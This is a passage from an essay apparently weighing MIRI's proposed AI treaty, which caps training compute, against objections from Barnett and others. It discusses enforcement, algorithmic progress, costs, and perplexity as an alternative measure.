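The treaty would also restrict research because of that condition. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match the abilities of an earlier run of 10^24 in a little over four years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold yearly progress, that would take two years. Developers could then reach the abilities the cap was meant to exclude without asking permission.

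MIRI also worries about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Steady improvement would at least give governments time to see that the cap was becoming too high, but a single discovery might give them little or no warning. Methods outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start, and MIRI says the treaty would fail if they succeeded.

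The treaty would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, perhaps from a list of algorithms that existed before the treaty. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done banned research. Governments would also rely on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

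MIRI and Barnett thus agree that a compute limit cannot last unless governments also slow the improvement of algorithms. Barnett sees the controls this would require as a reason not to seek an indefinite pause. MIRI thinks avoiding human extinction justifies them and points out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But a nuclear weapon requires scarce materials as well as knowledge, whereas an efficient learning algorithm might eventually need only a widely available computer. The less compute human-level learning actually requires, the more the treaty would depend on controlling what researchers know.

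### Objections to so low a cap

A low cap is harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips running 10^26 FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips running 10^24. The treaty would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that speed, they would reach 10^22 in about a week and a childhood's 5.7 × 10^23 in about 14 months. Such a run would be illegal without approval, but it might go undetected, and MIRI concedes that groups this small probably cannot be monitored reliably.

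The treaty would also give up some of the benefits of more advanced AI. Barnett argues that advanced AI could cure diseases and make people far richer, so delay would deprive people alive today of large benefits, while each additional year of safety research probably adds less than the one before. MIRI agrees that its treaty would sacrifice useful abilities and end the American lead in AI. To reduce the loss, the treaty would leave existing models available and make exceptions for specialised uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The size of the loss depends on how far existing models and the exempted systems could replace the more advanced ones the treaty prevents.

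Others worry that governments would abuse their power under the treaty, which would have them track researchers and supervise the world's AI chips. MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. But MIRI's argument depends on superintelligence coming soon. Someone who considers it distant or unlikely would think the treaty was sure to expand government power, only to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

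Some people would prefer to wait and pause AI when it reaches human level. They argue that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level systems could help with safety research. Dickens (2026) disagrees in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. MIRI's treaty paper gives one reason waiting could make control harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, and a model that can do AI research may help find algorithms that make the cap obsolete.

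A cap set at a childhood's compute would not stop AI development at human level either. Models trained on that much compute with current algorithms cannot do most adults' jobs, so the cap would stop developers far short of human level. If algorithms became more efficient than the brain's, developers would pass human level before reaching the cap.

### Limiting prediction instead of compute

A limit could instead apply to how well a model performs, regardless of how much compute it took to train. Performance could be measured by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

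For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a very short text, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. A lower score means better predictions.

Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity would not become looser as algorithms improved. A model trained on one childhood's compute would count the same as a model trained on 10^26 FLOP if both predicted the text equally well. The limit would also not require estimating the brain's operations per second.

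It would still need a way to infer ability from prediction error. Perplexity is calculated from the same error that scaling laws forecast, and MIRI points out that this error means nothing until someone connects it to what a model can do in the world. Comparing a model's score with a person's would not solve the problem, because a person could be poor at guessing the exact next word and excellent at running a company or designing an experiment.

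A limit on perplexity could also miss gains from later training. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Aguirre's cap would count the compute used for that training, and MIRI's treaty would limit it to 10^23 FLOP for existing models.
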